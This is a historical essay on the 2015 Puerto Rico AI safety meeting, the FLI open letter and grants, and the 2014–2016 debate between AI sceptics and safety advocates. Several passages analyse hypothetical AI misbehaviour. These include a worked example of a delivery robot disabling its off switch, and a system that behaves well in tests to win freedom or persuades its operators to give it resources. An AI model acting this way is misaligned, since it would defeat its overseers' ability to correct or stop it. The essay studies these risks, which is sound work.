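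FLI later published a list of participants. According to Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), there were 79, and Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) gives biographies of most of them. Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, attended. So did Richard Sutton, Elon Musk, Google's chief lawyer, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the three creators of AlexNet, who by then worked at Google. Nick Bostrom came with five colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, came with four of his. The AAAI panel had included nobody from either institute. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are not on the list, and apart from Sutskever and the DeepMind group, few of the people who had made deep learning work attended.

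### The programme

The organisers held separate sessions on questions that people often conflated. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious spoke about whether, how and when human-level AI would come. The organisers expressly left discussion of what such machines would do until the afternoon. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, followed by a panel with Legg, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Two further sessions dealt with jobs and with law, and people spent the early afternoons talking on the beach.

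*AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), published in *Wired*, reported some of what Tallinn told the meeting. Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, remembered a lunch at which Hassabis showed him a program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout. He admired the program, but McMillan quotes him as also seeing "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", because the ability had appeared so suddenly.

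Selman was much less worried. He told Popular Science that people new to the subject tend to confuse what is possible in principle with what is feasible, because the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A machine that improved itself might face the same limit. This is a good reason to doubt that more computing power automatically brings an intelligence explosion. The argument applies less to programs that find good approximate answers, as deep learning programs had begun to do.

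### Sutton's forecast

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had introduced the question of dates on the first morning. Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, argued that human-level AI is possible because people are biological machines, which engineers will eventually understand and then improve on. He put the chance that it would actually happen at about 90%. Humanity might destroy itself first, but otherwise he thought that the economic incentives were too strong, and the number of independent developers too large, for anyone to forbid it. His dates, which he called an educated guess, were:

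- a 25% chance by 2030;
- a 50% chance by 2040;
- a 10% chance of never.

That leaves 40% for some time after 2040. He advised his listeners to take the possibility into account in planning their careers.

The slides contain no calculation for these figures, but they give his reasons for optimism. He said that researchers in chess, Go, language processing and vision had believed human ideas would be the key, but each time large amounts of computation or data had mattered more. He expected general AI to come the same way, from simple learning methods that improve with more computing power. He also showed that Go programs had improved steadily since 2005, a trend that pointed to a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's program beat the world's top player in 2017, eight years earlier than the trend suggested.

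Sutton disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the danger. He thought that trying to keep intelligent machines under control amounted to slavery and would fail: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." He wanted laws and institutions through which people and machines could share power, and he accepted that people would become less important. The weak point of this proposal is that power-sharing among people works partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and Sutton expected the machines to be far more powerful than people.

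Sutton (2016) held much the same view a year later. In the abstract of *The Future of AI*, a lecture at the University of British Columbia, he wrote that artificial superintelligences were not imminent but "may well occur within our lifetimes".

Tegmark wrote on the website Edge that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI in their lifetime above 50%. He did not explain how he had counted, and the organisers had chosen whom to invite. His remark shows that serious researchers held this view, but not how common it was in the wider field.

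### What the letter said

FLI released an open letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. More than 70 people had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and by the end of the year FLI counted 8,600. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is less than a page long. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and its impact on society was likely to grow. They hoped for enormous benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

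The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "human-level" or "extinction". It makes no forecast and does not call for regulation or slower research. Its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Press coverage made the letter sound more alarming. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) wrote on the technology site CNET that experts were working to stave off the worst "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people".

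The signatories answered only the last of the four questions in the debate, whether to start work now. The work they had in mind covered much more than the dangers of superintelligence.

### The research priorities

A longer document accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published a version of it in AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The short-term half covers the effects of AI on jobs, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and technical work on reliability. The long-term half covers systems that learn with humanlike breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. *Research Priorities* divides the technical work in both halves under the same four headings. The table gives an example of each.

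| Problem | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Prove that the software in a self-driving car does so | Keep the proof valid when a system rewrites itself |
| Validity: is the specification what people want? | Notice that a robot vacuum told to clean up as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt and collect it again | Have a machine learn human values that nobody can write out in full |
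| Security: can someone misuse the system? | Keep intruders out | Contain a system that might itself try to break out |
| Control: can people still step in? | Hand the wheel back to a driver safely | Design a system that does not resist when people switch it off |

Bostrom's concerns therefore appear as harder versions of ordinary engineering problems. The robot vacuum and the paperclip factory, for example, both follow their instructions to the letter and differ mainly in how much damage they can do. Other long-term problems are new. Suppose a system accepts a redesigned version of itself only after proving that the new version reasons correctly. It then runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

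Russell and his co-authors defended the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire is not negligible, even if a fire is unlikely. They added that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, given how experts had erred before. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

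The Rutherford story is a little selective, because AI's own failed forecasts had mostly been too optimistic, but it only has to show that experts can be wrong. The insurance comparison has a bigger gap. It is a reply to people who think the probability is too low to bother with, but not to those who think early research would be useless, since a policy that would never pay out is not worth buying, however likely a fire is.

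### Why people who disagreed could sign

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed the letter, as did Oren Etzioni and Toby Walsh. Over the next two years, Etzioni and Walsh both argued against the fear of superintelligence. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* cited LeCun and George as examples of researchers who were not worried about runaway superintelligence. George, who had spoken in Puerto Rico and also signed the letter, said the field was nowhere near building anything that ordinary people needed to worry about.

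The signatories could all support the letter without contradicting their own views, since anyone who wants self-driving cars to be reliable can agree that AI systems should do what people want. Worried researchers could sign it without predicting a catastrophe, and sceptics could use it to show that their field was responsible.

Two participants understood its purpose differently. Selman told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm the public, and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he had arrived at the same event expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Selman and Soares could both be right, because "many challenges" could mean almost anything.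 For the same reason, the number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers feared superintelligence.

### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Popular Science had just reported that FLI felt no particular urgency about superintelligence. It added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on the issue.

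About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7.1 million, or 7% of the money requested. Musk's gift supplied about $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had helped to assess the proposals, gave the other $1,186,000, as its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for later.

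The projects were as varied as the research priorities. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists three on learning what people want by observing their behaviour, one on making AI systems explain their decisions, and others on the economy and on human control of weapons. Dietterich received a grant to study how a learning system can detect situations its designers did not foresee. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre run by Bostrom's institute and CSER, and MIRI received $300,000. These two awards made up about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers, many of whom had never worked on the subject.

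Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results but acknowledged flaws. FLI had encouraged finalists to ask for less money, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly for that reason. Deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, a serious gap because its success was a large part of why researchers had begun to listen. The sums were also small. According to McMillan, Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind, more than fifty times the total for all 37 grants.

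### Was it the turning point?

Soares called the meeting the turning point and expected some people to look back on it as the birthplace of AI alignment, the effort to give machines the aims that people intend. He had a stake in this account because MIRI had received some of the money and was to start a fundraising drive the next day. Some of his evidence still holds up. He estimated that fewer than five people had been working on the problem full-time a year earlier. Open Philanthropy, which had less reason to praise the organisers, described the grants as the first programme explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

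Other evidence for the meeting's influence is weaker. Soares mentioned AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics, but that took place in the last week of January 2015, so its organisers must have planned it before the Puerto Rico meeting. Horvitz had started Stanford's hundred-year study in 2014. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell as writing that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He named nobody, and he was an advocate, but if he was right, the meeting brought out a concern that already existed. Selman told *Wired* that recent advances in machine perception had made the issue more urgent, and the meeting had no part in those advances.

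The independent reporting also suggests that AI researchers as a whole had not come to fear superintelligence. The *Washington Post* feature found that, with a few exceptions, full-time AI researchers thought the fears were premature. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said the singularity "rarely comes up". *Wired* compared the meeting unfavourably with the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar, which had produced safety standards, whereas this one produced a list of research topics. FLI would seek agreement on principles at its own Asilomar meeting in 2017.

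The January 2015 meeting made it possible for researchers to work on AI safety without embarrassment. Grant money became available, and students who wanted to enter the field could point to the signatures of AI's most respected figures on the open letter. Many of those figures still thought the fear of superintelligence was misplaced, and they soon said so publicly. Dietterich and Horvitz, who had both signed, published an article that year that was mostly about nearer-term dangers.

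## The sceptics' arguments and the replies, 2014 to early 2016

The best-known sceptics built learning systems or robots for a living. Andrew Ng was chief scientist of Baidu, Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio led a large group at the University of Montreal. Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. They variously disputed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, that it would be dangerous, or that anyone could usefully prepare for it, but none argued that it was impossible. They did not always agree with one another.

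### Overpopulation on Mars

In the most quoted line of the debate, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He explained this most fully in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that first ran on the news site Fusion in early 2015. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying from pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on something so far away. In an answer on Quora, which HuffPost reprinted, he added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

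The comparison combines a forecast that dangerous AI is centuries away with a claim that nobody can do useful research on a machine so unlike any that exists. The claim about research would be a serious objection even if the forecast were wrong.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once told David McAllester that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI panel's group on long-term control, concluded that with so much uncertainty it was already prudent to think about safety. How urgent this uncertainty makes the work depends on how one spreads the probability over McCarthy's range. If every year in it is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI within 20 years is 15 ÷ 495, or about 3%, which is still far more than the chance that Mars will be overpopulated by then. If each doubling of the wait is equally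 likely, so that a wait of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 50 to 100, the chance is about 30%.

Stuart Russell usually answered confident forecasts with the story of Rutherford and nuclear energy. Another of his comparisons with nuclear physics bears on Ng's claim about research. Fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, and Russell expected control to become just as central to AI.

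The comparison is weaker than it looks. Fusion reactor designers must contain the fuel to produce any power, but a company can sell a useful AI system without knowing how to control a far more capable successor.

At a conference in March 2016, Ng conceded that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. Fortune (2016) reports that he did not mind other people forming committees on the subject but had no wish to join one. He thought the real problem was robots taking people's jobs. His choice is hard to fault as a decision about how to spend his own time, but it gives other people no reason to avoid the work, and he did not claim that it did.

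### Machines without human drives

LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that he was sure machines would eventually rival people in intelligence. His main objection to fearing them was about their motives. At NIPS in December 2015, he said that evolution had given people basic instincts for survival, and that machines would not have the drives that make people do bad things to each other. According to Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, he added that he could think of no reason to build self-preservation or curiosity into a machine.

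Others made the same point when the website Edge asked nearly 200 writers what they thought about machines that think. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collected passages from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and programmers. In one of these, Roger Schank wrote that nobody need worry about household robots forming a union, because computers, unlike human servants, have no needs of their own.

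LeCun starts from the premise that an intelligent machine need not want power or revenge, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom feared indifference rather than malice, and Eden illustrated the difference with the way people treat animals. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to.

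LeCun and Bostrom disagree about instrumental goals. In his Edge essay, Steve Omohundro repeated the claim that most systems would tend to acquire such goals, including staying switched on, without any designer putting them in.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 point if its parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. It predicts a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it is certain to succeed. It could disable the switch before setting out, but the delay would create a 1% chance of arriving too late. Its expected score is 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables the switch. A robot that picks the plan with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no survival instinct or feelings about being off.

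If the designers subtract more than 0.19 points for disabling the switch, the robot leaves it alone. But the robot may have other ways to avoid being switched off, such as taking a route where nobody can reach it, and the designers would have to think of all of them.

The example also depends on the robot knowing about its switch, being able to disable it, and taking it into account when making plans. Much of the AI of 2015 met none of these conditions. A program that labels photographs, for example, makes no plans, however well it labels them. LeCun stressed the difference between intelligence and autonomy in an interview for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Eden, who took the risk seriously, noted that Omohundro's argument covers only machines that improve themselves and pursue a goal under conditions such as a free market.

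So LeCun was right that intelligence alone does not produce a will to survive, but a capable planner with a goal may still act as if it had one, as Omohundro argued. Which point matters more depends on what people choose to build. LeCun saw no reason to build self-preservation into a machine, but there are obvious commercial reasons to build machines that carry out long tasks without supervision.

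### Limits on self-improvement

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, then the president and a former president of AAAI, gave the closest thing to an official response from the field. They published a first version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015 and a longer one, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, later that year. They wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had studied the matter formally, and that a system that redesigned itself might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

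Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. A driver with 10 parcels to deliver can visit the addresses in about 3.6 million orders. With 20 parcels, there are more than two billion billion. If a computer takes a day to check every order for 10 parcels, a computer a million times faster could check every order for only 15 in the same time. Bart Selman had made the same kind of argument in Puerto Rico, and Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, made it in his Edge essay. Norvig had spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

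This is a good argument against treating intelligence as magic, but a much weaker one against superintelligence, because delivery companies use shortcuts that find a good route quickly without checking every possible order. People face the same mathematical limits as machines, and nothing in complexity theory places those limits near human ability. A machine could fail to make peace in the Middle East and still be far better than people at designing computers or weapons.

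Dietterich described one way around the limit himself. In his Edge essay, he broke an intelligence explosion into four steps that a system would have to repeat:

1. It runs experiments on the world.
2. It discovers simplifying structures, which let it avoid calculations that would otherwise take too long.
3. It designs and builds new computing mechanisms and algorithms.
4. It gives these new mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process for themselves.

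Dietterich knew of no system that had done all this. He thought that the fourth step, unlike the first three, risked a chain reaction, so he proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can give its creations. Some people had objected that a devious system might persuade its operators to give it more resources. Dietterich called this great science fiction and said that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day when testing them.

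His proposal identifies something engineers could control, which most of the debate did not. But limits on resources during testing do not address Bostrom's concern that a system might behave well in tests so that people willingly give it more freedom afterwards. Eden warned that companies and governments may be tempted to loosen their controls to get ahead of rivals. Dietterich himself wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

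He and Horvitz were more interested in five nearer dangers: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named the third after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Their example was a self-driving car that is told to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and drives at 125 miles an hour. They said many superintelligence scenarios were versions of this danger. They therefore accepted much of Bostrom's premise about goals, but treated it as a familiar engineering problem that current research was already addressing. They also called for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to even a temporary loss of control.

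Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher, made the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which he presented at AAAI's conference in February 2016, he defined a technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered the paper point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), and a later survey of the field, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), judged Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". The table lists Walsh's six arguments, each with a possible reply.

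| Walsh's argument | His reasoning | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. | A machine might also have better ways of representing a problem, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out. |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so it is unlikely to be a tipping point. | The tipping point would be the ability to do AI research, which so far only people have. |
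| Meta-intelligence | Skill at a task is different from skill at improving oneself. | A machine that matched people at everything would match AI researchers at improving AI. |
| Diminishing returns | Early gains come easily and later ones are hard. | The gains may still add up to a great deal before they run out. |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical laws, or unknown laws of complex systems, may impose a ceiling. | Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think people are near it. |
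| Computational complexity | Even exponential growth in computing power cannot solve some problems. | People cannot solve them either. |

Walsh considered the meta-intelligence argument one of the strongest. He wrote that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the speech recognisers had done nothing to improve deep learning, and every advance in the method was "hard won by applying our own intelligence". He added that people also learn individual tasks far more easily than they learn how to learn. His argument accurately described AI in 2016, but it applies less well to the machine that Good and Chalmers had in mind, which could do whatever human researchers do, including inventing better learning methods. Walsh could still reply that such a machine might improve learning methods slowly, since thousands of clever people make slow progress at it.

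The strength of the diminishing returns argument depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the first gain. That multiple is 2 for r = 0.5, 10 for r = 0.9, and 100 for r = 0.99. Returns diminish in all three cases, but the process stops almost at once only in the first.

LeCun's objection to the singularity has the same gap. He told Piatetsky that progress that looks exponential may turn out to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off as some kind of friction slows it. He complained that futurists seemed to assume there would be no friction. The complaint is fair, and most growth does level off. But neither he nor Walsh had evidence about where the curve would flatten, and the danger depends on whether it flattens below human ability, just above it or far above it.

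Walsh wrote that AI would probably exceed human intelligence in "just 30 or 40 years", and that many of his colleagues thought so too, although many readers took his title as a dismissal of superintelligence. He expected that we would "program much of this painfully ourselves", without a sudden runaway. His conclusion is reassuring about the speed of the change, since a slow approach would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, but it leaves the problem of control because such a machine could still have the wrong goals.

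Yampolskiy had published a similar set of arguments in February 2015, almost exactly a year before Walsh, and he leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen. The two weighed much the same considerations and reached different conclusions, which suggests that the arguments were too general to settle the question.

### How far deep learning was from general intelligence

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub republished from his company's blog, Brooks argued that the field's successes were narrow, and pointed to how little his own robots knew. The Roomba circles over a patch of floor when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. It does not know that houses exist, that its job is to clean them, or that people have anything to do with the dirt. It treats a person in its path like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep knows that humans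 are a special kind of thing.

Brooks thought deep learning did not fill this gap. A network could find a category in videos that corresponded to cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no intentions, and it could not explain how it knew a fact or work out what would follow if that fact were false. A malevolent AI would need all of this, an understanding of human motives, and some way to outmanoeuvre people physically. Brooks thought this would most likely take centuries. He wrote that with spectacular luck AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" in 30 years, and he called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time".

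He used an example from flight to answer the claim that faster computers would close the gap. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a hundred years before engineers could make one land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Extra computing power helped, but the engineers mainly needed to understand the mathematics of stalling.

Brooks named the underlying mistake in an Edge essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015). We can safely assume that a person who correctly says a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy knows a great deal about babies and toys, but we can't assume this of a program that produces the same caption. He compared people who saw the captions and feared runaway AI to people who see a more efficient car engine and conclude that warp drives are imminent.

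His distinction between performance and competence was sound and still holds. His predicted dates had much weaker support. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than non-experts and tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. "To me that says that no one knows," he wrote. If so, nobody knew that it would take centuries either. His Edge essay contains further evidence against his confidence. Captioning programs performed much better in 2014 than researchers would have expected five years earlier. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change a network's weights, came thirty years before deep learning succeeded, and in the meantime many researchers were sure that the method had no future.

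Bengio was more moderate. In an interview with Will Knight of MIT Technology Review in January 2016, he said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". The writer Om Malik recommended the interview in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) as "much needed sanity". The forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes the main passages. Bengio said that the impressive results came from many years of small advances, "including mundane things like more data and computer power", and that people underestimated how much science remained to be done. Asked about machines that repeatedly improve themselves, he replied that "it's not how AI is built these days".

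That last answer was true, but the worry was about how people might build AI later. Bengio's remark about data and computing power could also support the opposite conclusion. If these had produced much of the progress, buying more of them might produce more progress, with fewer new ideas than he expected. Nobody could say in 2016 how far that would go. But he had not dismissed the danger altogether. Popular Science reported that a year earlier he had addressed the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown", and he later changed his mind about how soon the danger might come.

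These points bear on when human-level AI would come and whether anyone in 2015 knew enough about its design to make it safe. They do not affect most of Bostrom's argument, which did not depend on deep learning.

### Fear of a backlash

Some researchers worried more about alarm over AI than about AI itself. LeCun had written on Google+ in 2013 that "hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". In an IEEE Spectrum interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that AI winters came because "people claimed things they couldn't deliver". He told Piatetsky that researchers with a new technique feel as if they are speeding along a highway, when they are actually driving in thick fog through a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. This had happened with perceptrons, rule-based systems and earlier neural networks, and he thought it might happen with deep learning.

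Warnings that AI may soon be too powerful exaggerate its abilities, just as promises that it will soon be wonderful do. If governments and companies believed either and then saw modest results, they might stop funding the research. They might also restrict it out of fear. According to Eden, an American think tank even called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and a danger to technological progress.

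The leading advocates of safety research had not asked for a ban, however, and the open letter of January 2015 did not call for regulation. Eden himself argued that a ban would probably drive the work into private laboratories that nobody monitored. The alarm also did not scare off funders in the short term. By the end of 2015 it had helped to bring in Musk's $10 million and, as Conn noted, a $15 million grant for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Earlier AI winters had begun after funders did not get what they had paid for. In 2015 the largest funders were companies that already used deep learning in their products, so they had less reason to lose patience.

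Researchers on both sides drew lessons from genetic engineering. Some feared that AI would face a public backlash, as that field had. But LeCun told Popular Science that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far in the future, AI researchers should think about it and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done in the 1970s before genetic engineering was in wide use.

In February 2016, Bostrom spoke at AAAI's conference in Phoenix. Conitzer, who attended, saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. In the panel that followed, Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs when he said Bostrom's talk contained no data, although he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if everyone had immediately concentrated on how people might abuse DNA when Watson and Crick discovered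 its structure. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point but added that a field that cannot foresee its own progress will also miss some of the risks.

Dietterich asked what experiments could test whether an intelligence explosion would happen, which was the most useful question of the session. Researchers could try to measure one part of Bostrom's theory, how much harder each further improvement is than the last, but the debate of these years included very little such measurement.

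### The NIPS symposium of December 2015

The two sides argued face to face at "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium held in Montreal from 3 to 9 p.m. on 10 December 2015. The idea went back to a dinner at the previous year's NIPS, where several researchers agreed that if the people who built the technology stayed out of the public debate, others would speak for them. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organised the symposium with help from the Future of Life Institute, and CSER's *NIPS 2015* gives the programme. The two fullest reports, Conn's and Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), come from people at that institute, who wanted safety research to look respectable. An attendee's notes, *NIPS 2015 by the day*, provide a partial check on both.

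The afternoon talks dealt with near-term issues. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described how machines might replace mental work as engines had replaced muscle. Ian Kerr, a law professor, asked who is to blame when a doctor overrules a machine that turns out to be right. Both then joined Dietterich, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence and Cynthia Dwork on a panel.

Shanahan chaired the second panel, "Human-level AI – if, how, and when?", with LeCun, Ng, Dietterich, Gary Marcus and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Ng made a new comparison involving Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the sun, but the three accounts of it differ. According to Krakovna, he compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation there. In Conn's account, the comparison was to worrying about the difficulty of travelling there. According to the attendee's notes, he said that working on AGI was like working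 on colonising Alpha Centauri. The last version is the most sweeping, because it would imply that trying to build general AI was premature, as well as trying to make it safe.

Ng argued that even superforecasters, people with unusually good track records, cannot predict more than five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Shanahan replied that someone who is completely uncertain beyond five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty. This is a good reply, because Ng could consistently say that nobody knows or that the danger is hundreds of years away, but not both.

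LeCun did not want to talk about "human-level" intelligence, because he didn't know what it meant and thought human minds were much less general than people like to believe. He compared the path to general AI to crossing mountains in fog, where travellers can see some of the peaks ahead but not how many more lie behind them. He and Ng both mentioned the possibility of another AI winter. Marcus said the field had to prepare for better AI as well as for AGI, because security and risk problems had already appeared.

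Legg made the case for starting early. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized": the danger was less imminent than the media implied, but the technical problems were hard and few people were working on them. If a transition of such magnitude was coming, he said, it was better to prepare than to wait until "you already need some good answers". In the evening he proposed specific topics:

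- keeping a system's goals stable while it changes;
- making sure that people can interrupt it;
- confining it to a closed environment during tests;
- turning thought experiments such as Bostrom's into exact problems.

This was a direct answer to Ng's claim that nobody could work on the subject productively. Researchers could study interruption with programs as simple as DeepMind's Atari player, though Legg had no way to show that the results would carry over to much more capable systems.

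Bostrom opened the evening session. He said the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than like the steam engine. Percy Liang of Stanford University then spoke about how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do. Liang also joined Bostrom, LeCun, Ng, Legg, Dietterich, Dwork and Richard Mallah on the final panel.

The speakers agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Almost all expected AI to seriously damage the job market. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge, and he and Brynjolfsson rejected LeCun's suggestion that the world would adjust as it had after the steam engine. Ng said he was glad others were studying the ethics of AI. Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and hardly at all about whether to do it.

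She also wrote that all the panellists expected AI to become smarter step by step, without a single decisive event. That is probably too strong, because Bostrom leaned towards a fast takeoff. The attendee's notes also record a minor objection from somebody who thought people might one day see the moment when computers could read open-ended texts on any subject as the turning point.

A month later, LeCun and his colleagues at New York University held their own meeting on the future of AI. Max Tegmark (2016), who attended, reported much less agreement about dates than about benefits. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis hoped for major progress within decades. Dietterich spoke at length about remaining obstacles, and Horvitz said that general AI might be quite far off, because "we know so little about the magic of the human mind". Selman said that a good number of researchers could see systems covering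 perhaps 90% of human intelligence within a few decades. Shanahan said it was a common mistake to think that human-level AI was only a couple of years away, and another to think it was so distant that nobody needed to consider it.

### Scott Alexander's list

Press articles in early 2015 often contrasted worried celebrities with calm experts, and usually quoted Ng or LeCun as the experts. In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied with a list of eminent AI researchers who had taken the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Ten were living, including Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan, Sutton, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer, called Russell's concerns reasonable and expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued. The list ended with Turing and Good.

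The list disproved the claim that nobody who understood AI was concerned, but it does not support much more than that. Alexander included anyone who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk, and these are different beliefs. Moravec expected machines to displace people and welcomed it. Sutton thought that trying to control them was a mistake. Andrew Davison, a specialist in robot vision, expected superhuman AI in perhaps 20 or 30 years but mostly declined to say whether it would be good or bad. A list of names also cannot show what share of the field agreed with them, and the same is true of the quotations that Alexander's opponents favoured.

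Alexander then argued that there was hardly any controversy. In his account, both the sceptics and the worried researchers thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. He wrote that the two sides disagreed about "when we should start preparing", not about when human-level AI would arrive.

His claim explains how LeCun and Russell could sign the same open letter, and why Ng, despite his jokes about Mars, could say in Montreal that he was glad someone was doing the work. Horvitz, whom the press often presented as a sceptic, had said that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified the effort. Alexander was also right that the sides did not divide neatly by when they expected advanced AI to arrive. He noted that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the average expert in Bostrom's own survey.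 Walsh, who argued against the singularity, expected superhuman AI within 40 years.

But some of the sceptics did disagree widely about dates. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years and Brooks of centuries, while Sutton gave even odds by 2040. A commenter on the forum post about Bengio's interview distinguished between the sceptics more carefully than Alexander had, writing that Ng thought human-level AI absurdly far away, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought only that it was far from imminent and approved of people thinking ahead.

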